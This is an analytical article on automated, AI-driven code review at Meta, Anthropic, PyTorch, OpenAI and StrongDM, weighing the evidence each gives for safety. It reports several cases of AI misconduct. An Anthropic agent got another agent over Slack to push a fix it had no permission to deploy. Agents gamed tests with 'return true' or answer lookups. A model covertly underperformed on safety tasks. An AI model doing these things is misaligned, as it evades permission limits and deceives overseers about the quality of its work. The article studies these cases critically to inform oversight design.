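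The AI reviewer is a language model that reads the code and looks for signs of safety or risk. Removing dead code, adding logging and updating tests count as safe. If a change affects what the product does, the model must judge whether it is correct and simple enough to need no human review. Its confidence must also be at least 8 out of 10 for every part of the change, and a single sign of risk sends the whole change to a person. The threshold controls how strict the review is, but a confidence of 8 out of 10 does not mean that the model is right 80% of the time.

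Automated tests check changes without depending on a model's judgement, and Meta has also been adding to these. *Catching Bugs Before They Land* (Thummala, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes using language models to write "just-in-time" tests that catch bugs before a change is merged. Standing tests cover problems their writers anticipated, so a test made for a particular change could fill some of the gaps.

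Once a bot's change has passed, RADAR waits for a set period before merging it, and a person can reject it in that time. Nobody has to approve the change, as they would in ordinary review, so the wait protects Meta only if someone looks at the change before it merges. Templates can produce up to 2,000 changes a day, so most changes probably merge without anyone having looked at them.

### Changes to read later and changes to read never

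For human authors, RADAR has two levels of approval. The lower level, which Meta calls verification, lets the author merge immediately, but a colleague must review the change afterward. The higher level, which Meta calls approval, doesn't require a colleague to review the change at all.

To reach verification, a change must come from someone in an eligible job, such as a software engineer or data scientist, or from someone who has made more than 10 changes in the past year. Software engineering interns qualify after 60 days. The author must also belong to an on-call rotation, a group that takes turns responding to faults, so someone should be available to deal with a bad change. RADAR excludes certain files and phrases. By default, it then accepts only the safest 5% of changes by risk score, a much tighter limit than for trusted bots.

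RADAR automatically tests every verified change against stricter criteria for full approval. Both levels are optional, and authors can wait for a human reviewer instead.

With verification, a colleague should at least read the code eventually, but has less reason to hurry than under ordinary review because the author is no longer waiting. Meta's outcome measures don't include how many of these later reviews take place or how often anyone rejects a bot's change during the waiting period. Both numbers would help show how much human oversight remains in practice.

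### What the risk score can and cannot tell

Meta developed the Diff Risk Score to relax code freezes, periods such as the holiday shopping season when engineers could not ship changes in case something broke. The score let Meta hold back only risky changes. *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* (Mockus and Abreu, 2025) reports that Meta held back 16% of changes during the winter 2023 freeze. Engineers merged 42% more changes than a year earlier, and outages fell by 52%. Other things may have improved between the two winters, but the extra changes evidently did no great harm. Meta (2025) reports that during a partner event in 2024, engineers merged more than 10,000 changes that a freeze would have stopped, with minimal effect on users. By then the company had 19 uses for its risk tools.

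To produce the score, Abreu, Murali and colleagues trained a language model on past changes, each labelled 1 if it had caused a serious incident and 0 if it had not, as they describe in *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (2024). Given a new change's title, test plan and edited code, the model predicts the label, and the score is the probability it gives to a 1. Because incidents are so rare, the researchers had to make them much more common in the training data, which makes the score better for ranking changes than as a literal probability.

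Suppose that flagging the riskiest 10% of changes catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% have an incident rate of only about 0.44 times the average (0.40 divided by 0.90), but they still include 40% of the changes that cause incidents.

Abreu and colleagues tested their best model on 181,052 changes from one part of Meta in 2023, which had caused 305 incidents. The last column here follows from their results:

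| Riskiest changes flagged | Incidents caught | Incidents left in the rest | Incident rate of the rest, relative to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 26.2% | 73.8% | 0.78 |
| 10% | 42.3% | 57.7% | 0.64 |
| 50% | 88.5% | 11.5% | 0.23 |

On average, about one change in 590 caused an incident, compared with about one in 2,600 in the safest half. The language model did about equally well on changes from another part of the company, so the result was not limited to one team's code. But an older statistical model, based on about a dozen facts such as the author's experience and whether a file had been involved in earlier incidents, already placed the changes behind 84.6% of incidents in the riskiest half. The language model's advantage was larger at the top of the ranking than at the cut-off that matters most for RADAR.

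A more serious problem with using the score to decide which changes need no reviewer is that it estimates how likely a change is to cause an incident *after* a colleague has reviewed it, because Meta required a person to review every change when it collected the data. Some kinds of change may get low scores because they are harmless, and others because reviewers usually catch their faults. Without a reviewer, changes in the second group could be more dangerous than their scores indicate.

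This problem did not arise with code freezes, because people had reviewed the changes that Meta let through. RADAR's AI reviewer may catch the faults a colleague would have caught, but the old incident data can't show whether it does.

The training data also ended in May 2023, before coding agents were in common use. Abreu and colleagues warn that the model may get worse over time and need retraining. Agents may make different mistakes from people, and a model trained on people's mistakes might not detect them.

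The score is also best established for code. Code changes cause more of Meta's incidents than any other category, but configuration changes are another large cause, according to Meta, and in 2025 its models for scoring them were still at an earlier stage. The faulty firewall rule from the earlier example is a configuration change, so a company that wanted to use a system like RADAR for its firewalls could not assume that a score developed for code would work.

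### From the safest quarter to the safest half

Meta raised RADAR's risk cut-off from the 25th percentile to the 50th, so the safest half of changes could qualify instead of only the safest quarter. These changes still had to pass the other gates.

The 2023 results give a rough estimate of the risk in the added quarter. The safest half of changes contained 11.5% of incidents. If higher scores mean more risk, the second-safest quarter, which is the one being added, accounted for at least half of those incidents and possibly all of them. Its incident rate was therefore between 0.23 and 0.46 times the average, which is still low.

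A percentile limit is also relative. If agents began writing riskier code overall and Meta recalculated the percentiles, the safest half of changes would still fall within the limit, so RADAR would let through riskier changes without anyone altering the setting. A limit set at a fixed score would avoid this, as long as the score stayed accurate.

After the move, RADAR approved 60.31% of eligible changes, and 26.31% passed verification. The second rate is much higher than the default limit of 5% for human authors seems to allow. Perhaps many teams have looser limits, or the rate leaves out changes that failed earlier checks. Meta gives both rates only for the period after the move, so the size of the increase is unclear.

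Meta concludes that the looser limit did not make RADAR less safe, but its figures for reverts and incidents combine changes from before and after the move. The newly admitted quarter could have a noticeably worse record than the first, and the overall figures could still look good. Meta's engineers also point out that other parts of RADAR may have changed at about the same time.

### A fiftieth of the incident rate

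When Meta reported its results, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. On its busiest days it reviewed 25,000. RADAR-reviewed changes were reverted at a third of the rate of other changes and caused incidents at a fiftieth of the rate. Meta found both differences statistically significant.

But the two groups of changes were never alike, because RADAR is designed to pick changes that are unlikely to cause trouble and leave the rest to people. A lower rate of problems among the changes it picks therefore can't be credited to merging them automatically.

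In the 2023 data, the riskier half of changes contained 88.5% of the incidents and the safer half 11.5%, so the safer half's incident rate was about an eighth of the riskier half's, even though both had gone through the same human review. RADAR selects more strictly than this, excludes sensitive files, and turns away any change in which the AI reviewer finds a sign of risk. It would not be surprising if these filters lowered that ratio from an eighth to a fiftieth, even if the AI reviewer never found a bug.

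Selection could also explain why the gap in reverts is so much smaller. Meta trained the score to predict incidents, but engineers revert changes for many other reasons, sometimes only as a precaution. Choosing changes by this score should therefore filter out a larger share of incidents than of reverts.

Meta's counting method may widen both gaps a little. It divides by all the changes RADAR reviewed, including about 204,000 that RADAR did not merge. People may have merged many of these later, but any that never merged could not have caused an incident, so including them makes the rates look lower. In the extreme case where none merged, the revert rate per merged change would be just over half that of other changes, and the incident rate about one thirty-first. That would still be impressive, though mostly open to the same objection.

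Meta has one piece of evidence that addresses the objection more directly. Its experts examined the incidents and, as far as the brief description makes clear, concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. Unlike the overall rates, this compares RADAR with a human reviewer on the same changes. But the company that built the system made this judgement in hindsight, and probably about a small number of cases. If other changes caused incidents at the 2023 average rate, a fiftieth of that rate would be about 18 incidents among the 535,000 changes.

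None of this suggests that RADAR is unsafe. Its incident rate is very low, whatever the reason, and a company deciding whether to keep the system might care about little else. But the gap can't show that automated review is as good as human review, let alone better. Meta's engineers themselves call their evidence observational and warn that unmeasured differences could influence it. They add that engineers may fix faults without recording an incident, and that the cause is hard to identify when several changes merge close together.

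### The trial that Meta could run

Random assignment would have taken Vercel months but would be much quicker at Meta. Meta could send a random half of the changes RADAR approves to a human reviewer anyway. If these changes have a revert rate like Vercel's, RADAR handles enough of them on a busy day to detect a doubling of that rate.

Incidents would be much harder to study because they are rare. With 18 incidents in 535,000 changes, Meta would need about 700,000 changes in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling. People would have to review all the changes in one group, which is the work RADAR is supposed to save. It would take less work to have experienced engineers carefully read a random sample of merged changes and count the faults they find. The later reviews of verified changes could already provide some of this evidence.

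Meta has run randomised trials on high-risk changes. In *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues studied more than 15,000 changes from the riskiest 5%. Software assigned an additional reviewer to a random group of these changes. A change's author saw a warning if they tried to merge it without approval from that reviewer or another highly recommended one. The author could dismiss the warning by giving a reason, or address it by planning for a safe rollback, for instance by putting the new code behind a switch.

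Reviewers in this group commented more, and authors revised their changes more often. The share of changes whose final version no longer counted as high-risk rose by 9.56%, while reviewing time rose by only 0.45%. Because assignment was random, the extra reviewer and the warning probably caused these differences. But the main measure of safety was the risk score, which an author can lower without making the product safer, for example by moving some of the risky lines into a separate change. The trial shows that people paid more attention to the riskiest changes, which is the aim of risk routing, but it does not show that they prevented any incidents.

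### A reduction of more than 100%

Meta reports that RADAR reduced the median time to close a change by "over 330%", but a time can't fall by more than 100%. Meta most likely means that human-reviewed changes took 330% longer, or 4.3 times as long, which would make RADAR's median about 77% lower. If Meta meant 3.3 times as long, the reduction would be about 70%.

The median time changes spent waiting for and undergoing review fell by a more modest 35%. Both comparisons have the same weakness as the incident rates, because RADAR handles simple changes, and a human reviewer would presumably have handled many of those faster than average too.

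Meta tried to allow for this with a method similar to difference-in-differences. This compares how much one group changed over time with how much another did, so that lasting differences between the groups cancel out. It works only if both groups would have followed the same trend without RADAR. Meta's engineers acknowledge this assumption but do not publish the full model, so outsiders can't check how well the assumption holds. Removing the wait for a person very plausibly saves a lot of time, but the amount is less certain than the precise percentages suggest.

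### What colleagues no longer learn

RADAR also gives engineers fewer chances to learn about each other's code. Meta's engineers analysed the network of who shares knowledge with whom through review. They consider the trade-off favourable for now because RADAR's changes differ from those that people typically review. Few engineers would learn much from reviewing a bot's deletion of unused code. Meta's engineers warn that the balance may shift as RADAR covers more changes, which it already does since the limit moved from the safest quarter to the safest half.

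Lost knowledge could eventually weaken the review of risky changes too. Paraspatki and colleagues built a system that chooses the extra reviewer for a high-risk change, favouring people who have recently written, reviewed or commented on the same files. In a trial on more than 5,000 changes, the people it chose left 9.94% more comments than those an older system picked. If RADAR handles most of the routine changes to a file, fewer people will have read that file recently when a risky change arrives. The system would still recommend someone, but that person might not know the code well.

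### PyTorch's narrower version

Meta's engineers caution that RADAR may not work as well elsewhere. Most of Meta's code is in one large repository with standard tools and extensive automated testing. A company with weaker tests would rely more heavily on the AI reviewer.

PyTorch, which began at Meta, is a widely used open-source library for building AI systems. Its team is trying its own version of RADAR. PyTorch (2026) announced the plan in May in a guide to AI coding, which says that some of the team had used RADAR inside Meta and that its approvals "are good". This is encouraging because it comes from people who work with the system, but the guide gives no figures. By November the new version, GreenLight, was approving pull requests from PyTorch's own maintainers, according to InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026).

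The plan limited automatic approval to changes written by maintainers who were already allowed to approve changes to those files, because RADAR depends on trust in the author. It would therefore give a project like DataFusion little help with pull requests from strangers.

Under PyTorch's guide, authors are also expected to read every line an agent writes for them, and as of May PyTorch did not accept AI-generated code that nobody had reviewed into its main repository. If maintainers follow the guide, a change approved by GreenLight has still had one human reader, who knows that part of the code and is responsible for it. At Meta, a change from an agent template can reach the main version without anyone having read it.

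## Anthropic: AI agents as the main reviewers

At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, AI agents review every pull request, including the dangerous ones, and people read only some. Meta's AI reviewer, by contrast, is one of several filters and works mainly on changes that already look safe. Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, described Anthropic's review process in August 2026. The company sells similar tools to other companies, so it has a commercial interest in showing that the process works.

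### How Anthropic divides the reading

Claude writes about 80% of the code that Anthropic merges. An internal version of Claude Tag, an agent that takes requests in Slack, merges more than half of all code. These figures don't show how many changes merge unread, because merging a change is separate from approving it. Clinton writes that engineers own the final approval, but he also describes software approving changes by itself.

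When a pull request opens, several agents examine it, each with a narrow task and access to records of past incidents. Clinton prefers this to one general reviewer because each agent can concentrate on one concern, and if an attacker manipulates one agent, the others may catch its mistake. An agent that reports a problem must also write a proof that the problem is real. Conventional scanners run alongside the agents. Other tests check rules that must always hold, such as that one user can never read another's data, and the tests can trigger further reviews by people.

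Anthropic sorts its code by risk, and some entire codebases require strict human approval. Elsewhere an agent can approve a change, and software logs each approval with the reasons for it. People then read a sample of these approvals, weighted towards the riskier changes.

### Thirty thousand changes a day

Anthropic merged around 2,500 code changes a day in May 2026 and over 30,000 a day as of September, according to figures it published when it replaced its source control, the system that stores its code and the code's history (Anthropic, 2026). If a person took 15 minutes to read each change, reading 30,000 would take 7,500 hours, or about 940 people reading for eight hours each.

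The comparison probably exaggerates the growth. Willison (2026), in *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*, describes the company's chart as showing about 17,000 merges a day in early September and a peak of 30,401 on 9 September. The September figure therefore looks more like the busiest day's count, while the May figure is an average. Anthropic also moved from pull requests to change requests in its own new review system between late May and mid-July. If engineers and agents submit smaller changes in the new system, the count would rise faster than the amount of code. But even 17,000 changes a day would need more than 500 full-time readers.

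Review by agents costs less than that but is still expensive. According to Anthropic's documentation, Code Review, the version it sells, averages $15 to $25 per review, four to seven times what each attempt costs Assembled. At those prices, reviewing 30,000 changes once each would cost $450,000 to $750,000 a day. Anthropic presumably pays much less to run its own models. Clinton expects the company's total spending on review to keep growing with the volume of code, but thinks the cost per unit will fall.

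### Trial periods, planted faults and samples

A new AI reviewer at Anthropic starts in what Clinton calls shadow mode, where it posts comments for a person to approve. It stays in this mode until the security team trusts it. The team also tries to get malicious changes past it.

Shadow mode uses real changes, so it can show how often the agent raises false alarms and whether it finds the faults that people find, but it can't reveal faults that both miss. Tests with planted faults can reveal such misses because the testers know what is there, but they cover only the kinds of fault that the testers thought of. It also takes many planted faults to show that a reviewer is reliable. By the rule of thumb used for Meta's templates, an agent that catches all of 20 planted faults could still miss up to 15% of similar ones. It would have to catch about 300 without a miss to lower that limit to 1%.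 Clinton does not report how many faults the team planted, how many the agents caught or how long a trial lasts.

Once an AI reviewer can approve changes, the main way to learn whether it should keep doing so is for people to check a sample. Suppose agents approve 9,000 low-risk and 1,000 medium-risk changes in a day, and people read 45 of the low-risk ones and 100 of the medium-risk ones. At 15 minutes each, this takes about 36 hours, compared with 2,500 hours to read every change. But even if people find no faults among the 45, up to 6.7% of the low-risk changes, or about 600, could still be faulty. If they had still found none after 20 days and 900 low-risk changes, that limit would fall to about 0.3%, assuming that the agents stayed the same and the readers would have noticed any fault.

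A sample like this can show that a reviewer has become worse, but it will rarely stop a particular bad change. If the classifier put the faulty firewall rule from the earlier example in the low-risk group, there would be a 0.5% chance of anybody reading it, possibly only after it had merged. Clinton does not say what share of approvals people at Anthropic read.

### What 54% and "a third" leave out

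Clinton reports that the share of pull requests with substantive review comments has risen from 16% to 54%. InfoQ (2026) had already reported this figure in April, when Anthropic presented the tool as support for human reviewers and it did not approve anything. The rise therefore came when Anthropic added AI review to human review, and is not evidence about approving changes without a person.

A substantive comment may also be wrong or unimportant. Anthropic said in the spring that engineers had marked fewer than 1% of findings as incorrect, but that count excludes bad comments that engineers ignored. The agents also commented more often on larger changes, finding something in 84% of pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines and in 31% of those with fewer than 50. None of these figures measures how many bugs the agents missed.

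Some of the comments are valuable. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes a change that would have broken a service's authentication. The agents flagged it as critical, and the engineer later said they would not have caught it on their own.

Clinton's other figure is more relevant to safety, because it concerns bugs that did harm. Anthropic found that its current automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents at claude.ai, its chat service. All of those bugs had got past the reviewers at the time, so the figure can't show whether agents would also catch the bugs that human reviewers caught before merging.

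Suppose, using invented numbers, that human reviewers catch 60 of every 100 bugs and the other 40 cause incidents. Agents that catch a third of the 40 would stop about 13 more, so people and agents together would catch 73. Agents working alone would also have to catch 47 of the 60 bugs that people used to catch to match the old total. The figure of a third is therefore good evidence for adding AI reviewers, but it tells us almost nothing about whether human reviewers can be removed.

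The test may also have been too easy. Anthropic's agents can consult records of past incidents, which would help them recognise the same bugs unless the company withheld those records during the test. Clinton does not say whether it did, or how many incidents it examined. He also cites Intercom's experience with automatic approval as support, though that evidence has weaknesses too.

### Zero, one or two people

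The team that builds Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, works in a separate repository and has published more detail about its reviews. Team members Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar described them in a July interview with Willison (2026), *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*. A named owner reviews every change to the most critical parts of the product, such as the system prompt (the standing instructions that Claude Code gives its model). Claude does all the reviewing for the outer layers.

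It took the team more than six months to get that far. At first, people reviewed everything. The team stopped requiring human review of particular files once the AI reviewer was, in Wu's words, "catching 100% of the issues there". She must mean the issues that somebody had found. Once people stop reviewing those files, the team can no longer compare the AI's reviews with theirs, so it has to detect any decline in other ways. When a change causes an incident, the team adds it to a set of test cases, which it uses to check new models and changes to the reviewer. This should stop the reviewer from missing the same bug again, but a new kind of bug enters the set only after it has caused an incident.

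*How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) reports that Claude was writing about 90% of Claude Code by October. Before a pull request opens, Claude runs the tests and a second agent reviews the change. After it opens, several agents look for bugs in parallel, others vote on whether each finding is real, and a separate review looks for security flaws. Any unresolved finding blocks the merge. A classifier then decides whether zero, one or two people must approve the change, although changes to some files always need a person's approval. New features go first to Anthropic's employees and then to customers in a staged rollout.

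The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, and that person can be the author. A change could therefore meet the goal even if the only person who reads it is the engineer who requested it, and that engineer may overlook whatever the request left out.

From June to September, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share that the team reverted fell by more than 40%. If merges exactly doubled and the share fell by exactly 40%, total reverts would have risen by 20%. Customers are affected by the total number of faults, so they may have seen less improvement than the fall in the share. The lower share is still encouraging, but better review is only one possible cause, because Anthropic also released several new models in those months that may have written better code. The team can also turn off a faulty feature without reverting the change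 behind it, so some faults may not be counted as reverts.

Agents can also create extra work for each other. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that one pull request went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, and that a reviewer spent most of its effort on existing code. According to paddo's *Claude Reviewing Claude* (2026), the reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change. InfoQ also reports the team's claim that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the codebase, although that may be true of any large product.

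### Claude Ship

Anthropic began selling a similar process in November, and its *Introducing Claude Ship* (2026) describes three agents. Code Review looks for bugs. PR Steward repairs failing tests, resolves conflicts and responds to reviewers' comments, but Anthropic designed it not to approve or merge anything. Claude Approvals can then approve routine changes if the customer's policy, kept as a file in the repository, allows it. With all three, Claude can write, review, repair and approve a change.

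The customer can still require human approval. According to Anthropic's *Claude Ship*, the policy can set how many people must approve a change, whether the author counts as one of them, and which sensitive code always needs a person's approval. As with Vercel's prompt, someone other than the author should have to approve any edit to the policy file.

PR Steward changes what authors learn from review, as well as how long review takes. *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026) reports that on the Claude Code team, an agent commonly fixes what a reviewer has found before the author returns to the pull request. Osmani finds this more productive and enjoyable because it interrupts him less. But an author who never has to fix a mistake may not learn why it was a mistake.

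Anthropic advises customers to start Claude Approvals in observe mode, where it posts decisions but approves nothing, and to enforce its decisions once they match those of the customer's reviewers. This is a sensible precaution but a weak test when reviewers approve nearly everything. If they approve 97 of 100 changes, software that approves all 100 will agree with them 97% of the time and catch none of the three they rejected. Customers would learn more by examining the disagreements and planting faults, as Anthropic's own security team does.

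Anthropic has a commercial interest in the claims in its sales material. In the launch post, it cites the Claude Code team's falling revert rate and offers eligible enterprise customers at least $10,000 in credits, to use within 30 days of claiming them. It also warns that Claude Ship may miss bugs and security vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *The AI-Native SDLC playbook* advises customers to reserve human review for regulated and critical code, as Anthropic does. Some early users remain cautious. An engineering director at TELUS, a Canadian telecommunications company, says on the product page that his company keeps a human in the loop.

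### The agent that asked another agent for help

When an alert goes off at Anthropic, an incident-response agent reads the system's logs, looks for the cause and writes a report. Sometimes it also writes a fix, but it can't deploy one. Clinton says it can only create documents, post in company channels and read the logs. The company deliberately left deployment to a separate system that includes a human reviewer.

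After Anthropic upgraded the model, the agent used Slack to contact another instance of Claude that could write code, and asked it to push the fix. Nobody had told it to do this. A human review gate caught the change, as Anthropic had intended. Clinton does not report any problem with the fix itself.

Each agent had the permissions Anthropic intended. The combination was the problem, because permission to post in Slack let the first agent get other agents there to do anything they would do on request. Security engineers call a similar problem the confused deputy, in which a program with few permissions gets a more powerful one to act for it. In Amazon's December outage, by contrast, a single role was too broad, so reviewing that role alone could have found the mistake.

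Clinton concludes that a company must count access to other agents among an agent's permissions. The company should also set limits on what an agent can reach and do, and those limits should not depend on the agent's instructions or on beliefs about what the model can do. The timing supports him, because an agent that had never asked another for help began to do so when the model changed. Its earlier record was therefore a poor guide to what it would do later, and a set of past coding bugs would not have tested for this behaviour either.

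Anthropic still lets its agents talk to each other, and they now do so routinely on Slack. Clinton recommends giving each agent a separate identity with the minimum permissions for one job, and having agents coordinate in the same channels as people. Anthropic also logs every message between agents and raises an alert if an agent does something it shouldn't. Under a stricter design, an agent that receives a request could use only the permissions of whoever sent it. The request to push the fix would then have failed before it reached a reviewer.

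The episode also complicates the case for removing people from review, because a person was the last barrier. If the fix had touched code that agents may approve alone, the request could have gone from one Claude to another and then to Claude reviewers, and a person might have learned of it only from the log.

### Can Claude check Claude's work?

Clinton argues that narrow review agents do not share biases and blind spots. Separate contexts do provide some independence. The agent that wrote a change worked from a long conversation, which may include a wrong assumption about what the user wanted. A reviewer that starts without that conversation does not inherit the assumption. An agent that looks only for security flaws may also notice one that a general reviewer would miss.

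But agents that use the same model have learned the same things, so they may miss the same bugs. Suppose that each agent misses 20% of bugs. If their misses were independent, three agents would all miss a given bug only 0.8% of the time. If instead half of each agent's misses are bugs that no copy of the model can recognise, all three will miss about 10% of bugs, and adding more copies won't bring that below 10%. Voting doesn't solve this, because the Claude Code team's agents vote only on bugs that another agent has already reported.

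paddo, a programmer who has a second company's model review changes after Claude, raises this objection to the Claude Code team's process, in which every AI reviewer is Claude. Over five weeks, paddo's logs include 51 reviews by Codex, Grok or Gemini of changes that Claude had already reviewed. In 29 of them, the other model found at least one serious bug that Claude then confirmed. One bug counted a refund twice, and another let one user read another's files.

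These numbers are weaker evidence than they seem. The 44 serious bugs came from only about ten changes, and one large pull request accounts for 12 of the 29 reviews. Some of the bugs entered the code after Claude's review, and Claude was running at medium effort. paddo calls the result "a signal, not a benchmark". The logs also lack the most useful comparison, a second review by Claude. If a second Claude review would have found most of the same bugs, the benefit came from reviewing twice rather than from using a different model.

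paddo's other tests are better evidence that a model repeats its own mistakes, although they involve writing code and not reviewing it. On one task, Claude Opus failed the same two tests in all four attempts, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. On another, models from every company failed. A second model therefore seems likely to catch some faults that the first can't, but it may share others. It also adds work, because about a quarter of the second models' findings were wrong.

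The LeadDev survey suggests that many other companies also let agents review their own code. Assembled already uses models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. A company that trusts only one supplier's models could still get independent checks from ordinary tests, fixed rules and staged rollouts, which do not depend on a model recognising a fault.

Even a fully independent reviewer can miss a problem if it looks only for bugs. According to Anthropic's documentation, Code Review focuses by default on faults that would break a running product rather than on missing tests. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that one of its models had done weaker work on some tasks without disclosing it. This is a reason to check whether an agent did the whole job as well as whether its code works.

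### 3,109 pull requests with human or AI reviewers

In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, Chowdhury, Ferdous and two colleagues (2026) compared AI and human review using 3,109 agent pull requests from AIDev, the public dataset described earlier. Some of these had received comments but no formal decision from a reviewer. Within that group, developers merged 45.2% of the 281 that only AI reviewers had commented on and 68.4% of the 1,176 that only people had commented on. When both had commented, the merge rate was between 61% and 68%. The researchers conclude that AI reviewers should not replace human ones.

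This large gap does not show that the AI reviews were worse, because people comment on pull requests that interest them, while AI reviewers often comment automatically on any that come in. A change that a project's maintainers don't care about may get only automated comments and then stay open or be closed, however good those comments are. Consistent with this, 20% of the pull requests with only AI reviewers were still open, compared with 10% of those with only human reviewers. Excluding the open pull requests narrows the gap from 23 percentage points to about 20, but maintainers' lack of interest could also explain many of the closures.

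Whether a change was merged is also a poor measure of review quality, because a reviewer who finds a serious flaw may be right to block the change. The comparison leaves out pull requests that a person formally approved or sent back for changes, where human review had its clearest effect.

Chowdhury and Ferdous suggest that unhelpful comments led developers to abandon pull requests. Among the 98 closed pull requests that had only AI reviewers, they found that in 60%, no more than three comments in ten raised an important problem. They identified such comments partly by keywords, so they may have missed useful ones worded differently. More importantly, they did not do the same analysis for merged pull requests. If those had as many unhelpful comments, the comments would not explain why developers abandoned the closed ones.

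The "AI reviewers" in the study also include conventional security scanners. GitHub's security bot commented on 36 of the 98 closed pull requests, more than any other reviewer. The results therefore cover a mix of tools from 2025, few of which resemble the groups of agents Anthropic now uses. Chowdhury and Ferdous caution that correlation does not imply causation.

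## OpenAI and StrongDM: teams that stopped requiring people to read code

Anthropic still requires human review for some code. In February 2026, two small teams published accounts of working without that requirement. A team building a new product at OpenAI made human review optional for every change, while a team at StrongDM, which makes software that controls employees' access to a company's systems, banned human review altogether.

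### OpenAI: a million lines with few gates

In *Harness engineering*, Lopopolo (2026) describes how his team at OpenAI built an internal product without writing any code by hand. Three engineers began with an empty repository in late August 2025 and directed Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Five months later they had merged about 1,500 pull requests, and the repository held roughly a million lines, including tests, documentation and internal tools. Hundreds of people at OpenAI had used the product. The team averaged 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day and has since grown to seven engineers.

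A million lines in 1,500 pull requests averages about 670 lines per pull request, and each engineer was responsible for more than 2,300 new lines a day. Reading those lines at ten a minute would take almost four hours.

Codex reviews its own change, asks other agents to review it, and revises the code until they approve it. People can review it too, but don't have to. The repository has "minimal blocking merge gates", and the team often reruns a test that fails at random instead of holding up the change. Lopopolo argues that when agents produce far more than people can attend to, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". He adds that this policy would be irresponsible in a low-throughput team. In a later talk, also called *Harness Engineering* (2026), he explains that waiting for human review kept pull requests open longer, while large, overlapping changes were already causing merge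 conflicts.

The team also had to make its AI reviewers less strict. Lopopolo says in Latent Space's podcast interview *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires* that the coding agent at first accepted every review comment, so it never stopped revising some changes. The team told the reviewers to lean towards merging and allowed the coding agent to reject or postpone their comments. This helps changes get merged, but it makes the reviewers' approval weaker evidence that a change is sound.

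The "0% human review" in the podcast's subtitle is an exaggeration. Most human review has moved to after the merge, when Lopopolo looks at a sample of the code to learn where the agents are struggling. A person also decides when to prepare a release, and someone must approve a smoke test (a quick check that the main functions work) before the app goes out. A bad merge therefore reaches users only if it is still in the code at release. Lopopolo also stresses that the codebase was new and that he was building an app, not infrastructure that must almost never fail.

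He gives no defect or revert counts, but says the team used to spend every Friday cleaning up what he calls "AI slop", because Codex copied bad patterns already in the code. One day a week is less than half the time it would have taken to read every line. The team later wrote its standards into the repository as rules. Background agents now look for violations and open small clean-up pull requests, most of which a person can review in under a minute.

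Böckeler (2026), an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, objects in *Harness Engineering* that these measures keep the code tidy but do not verify that the product does what it should. Böckeler also points out that OpenAI benefits if people believe AI can maintain code. The first criticism is a little too strong, because Codex can launch the app, reproduce a bug, and record videos of the app before and after a fix. But Lopopolo acknowledged in his talk that the agents tested the finished app poorly at first because they lacked the tools and instructions.

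### What StrongDM checks instead of code

StrongDM's three-person team barred people from writing or reviewing code. McCarthy (2026), then StrongDM's chief technology officer, calls the result a software factory in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*. McCarthy also suggested that a team spending less than $1,000 a day per engineer on AI models had room for improvement.

The team soon found that ordinary tests were not enough. StrongDM's agents wrote `return true` to pass narrow tests. For example, if the tests for a function that checks whether a user may open a file only try users who may, a function that always returns true will pass. An agent that can edit the tests can also rewrite them to match faulty code.

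StrongDM therefore uses scenarios, which describe a user's task from beginning to end. One might follow a new employee who joins the finance department, gains access to the payroll folder, moves to another department and loses that access. The team often stores scenarios outside the codebase, where the coding agent can't see or change them. In *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, Willison (2026), who visited the team in October 2025, compares this to aggressive testing by an outside quality team.

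Running thousands of such scenarios against real services would be slow and expensive, and some would be dangerous. The team had agents build working copies of Okta (a login service), Jira, Slack, Google Docs, Google Drive and Google Sheets. Willison understood that the agents worked from each service's public documentation. Jay Taylor, who created the copies, added that the team also aimed for full compatibility with popular software libraries that programmers use to connect to the real services. The copies let the team run thousands of scenarios an hour and simulate failures it could not safely cause in a live service. But the results are less reliable where a copy behaves differently from the real service. For example, if the real Google Drive took several minutes to withdraw someone's access and the copy did it instantly, a scenario could pass even though the product failed to account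 for the delay.

McCarthy's measure of success is "satisfaction". Each run through a scenario counts once, and an AI model can judge whether its outcome would probably satisfy the user:

satisfaction = runs likely to satisfy the user / all runs

Measuring satisfaction as a fraction suits software that contains AI and may behave differently each time, but it can hide a serious fault. Suppose the team runs 100 scenarios 50 times each and 4,900 of the 5,000 runs succeed, for a satisfaction of 98%. The 100 failures could be one in each scenario, or they could be two scenarios that fail every time. If one of those two tests whether the software removes access from an employee who has left, the software has a serious fault despite scoring 98%. The measure also depends on whose satisfaction counts, since a user who has been given too much access is unlikely to complain.

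Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) objects that an AI judge may share the coding agent's blind spots, as when Claude reviews Claude's code. Ordinary software can check some outcomes instead, such as whether the copy of Google Drive let a particular user open a file. Stanford Law School also asks who is accountable for a failure in code that no person has seen. McCarthy reports neither a satisfaction score nor a defect rate, so outsiders can't tell how well the method worked.

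### How much hidden tests add

Better evidence supports hiding some tests. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a small file reader to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests combined those features in ways the written specification required. For a database, the visible tests might check sorting, grouping and joining tables separately, and a hidden test would use all three in one query.

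Agents passed nearly all the visible tests but often did much worse on the hidden ones. With Claude Code, the gap was roughly 43 to 48 percentage points. The gap was smaller for stronger models and grew with program size. At the 90th percentile, it grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the answers to the visible tests.

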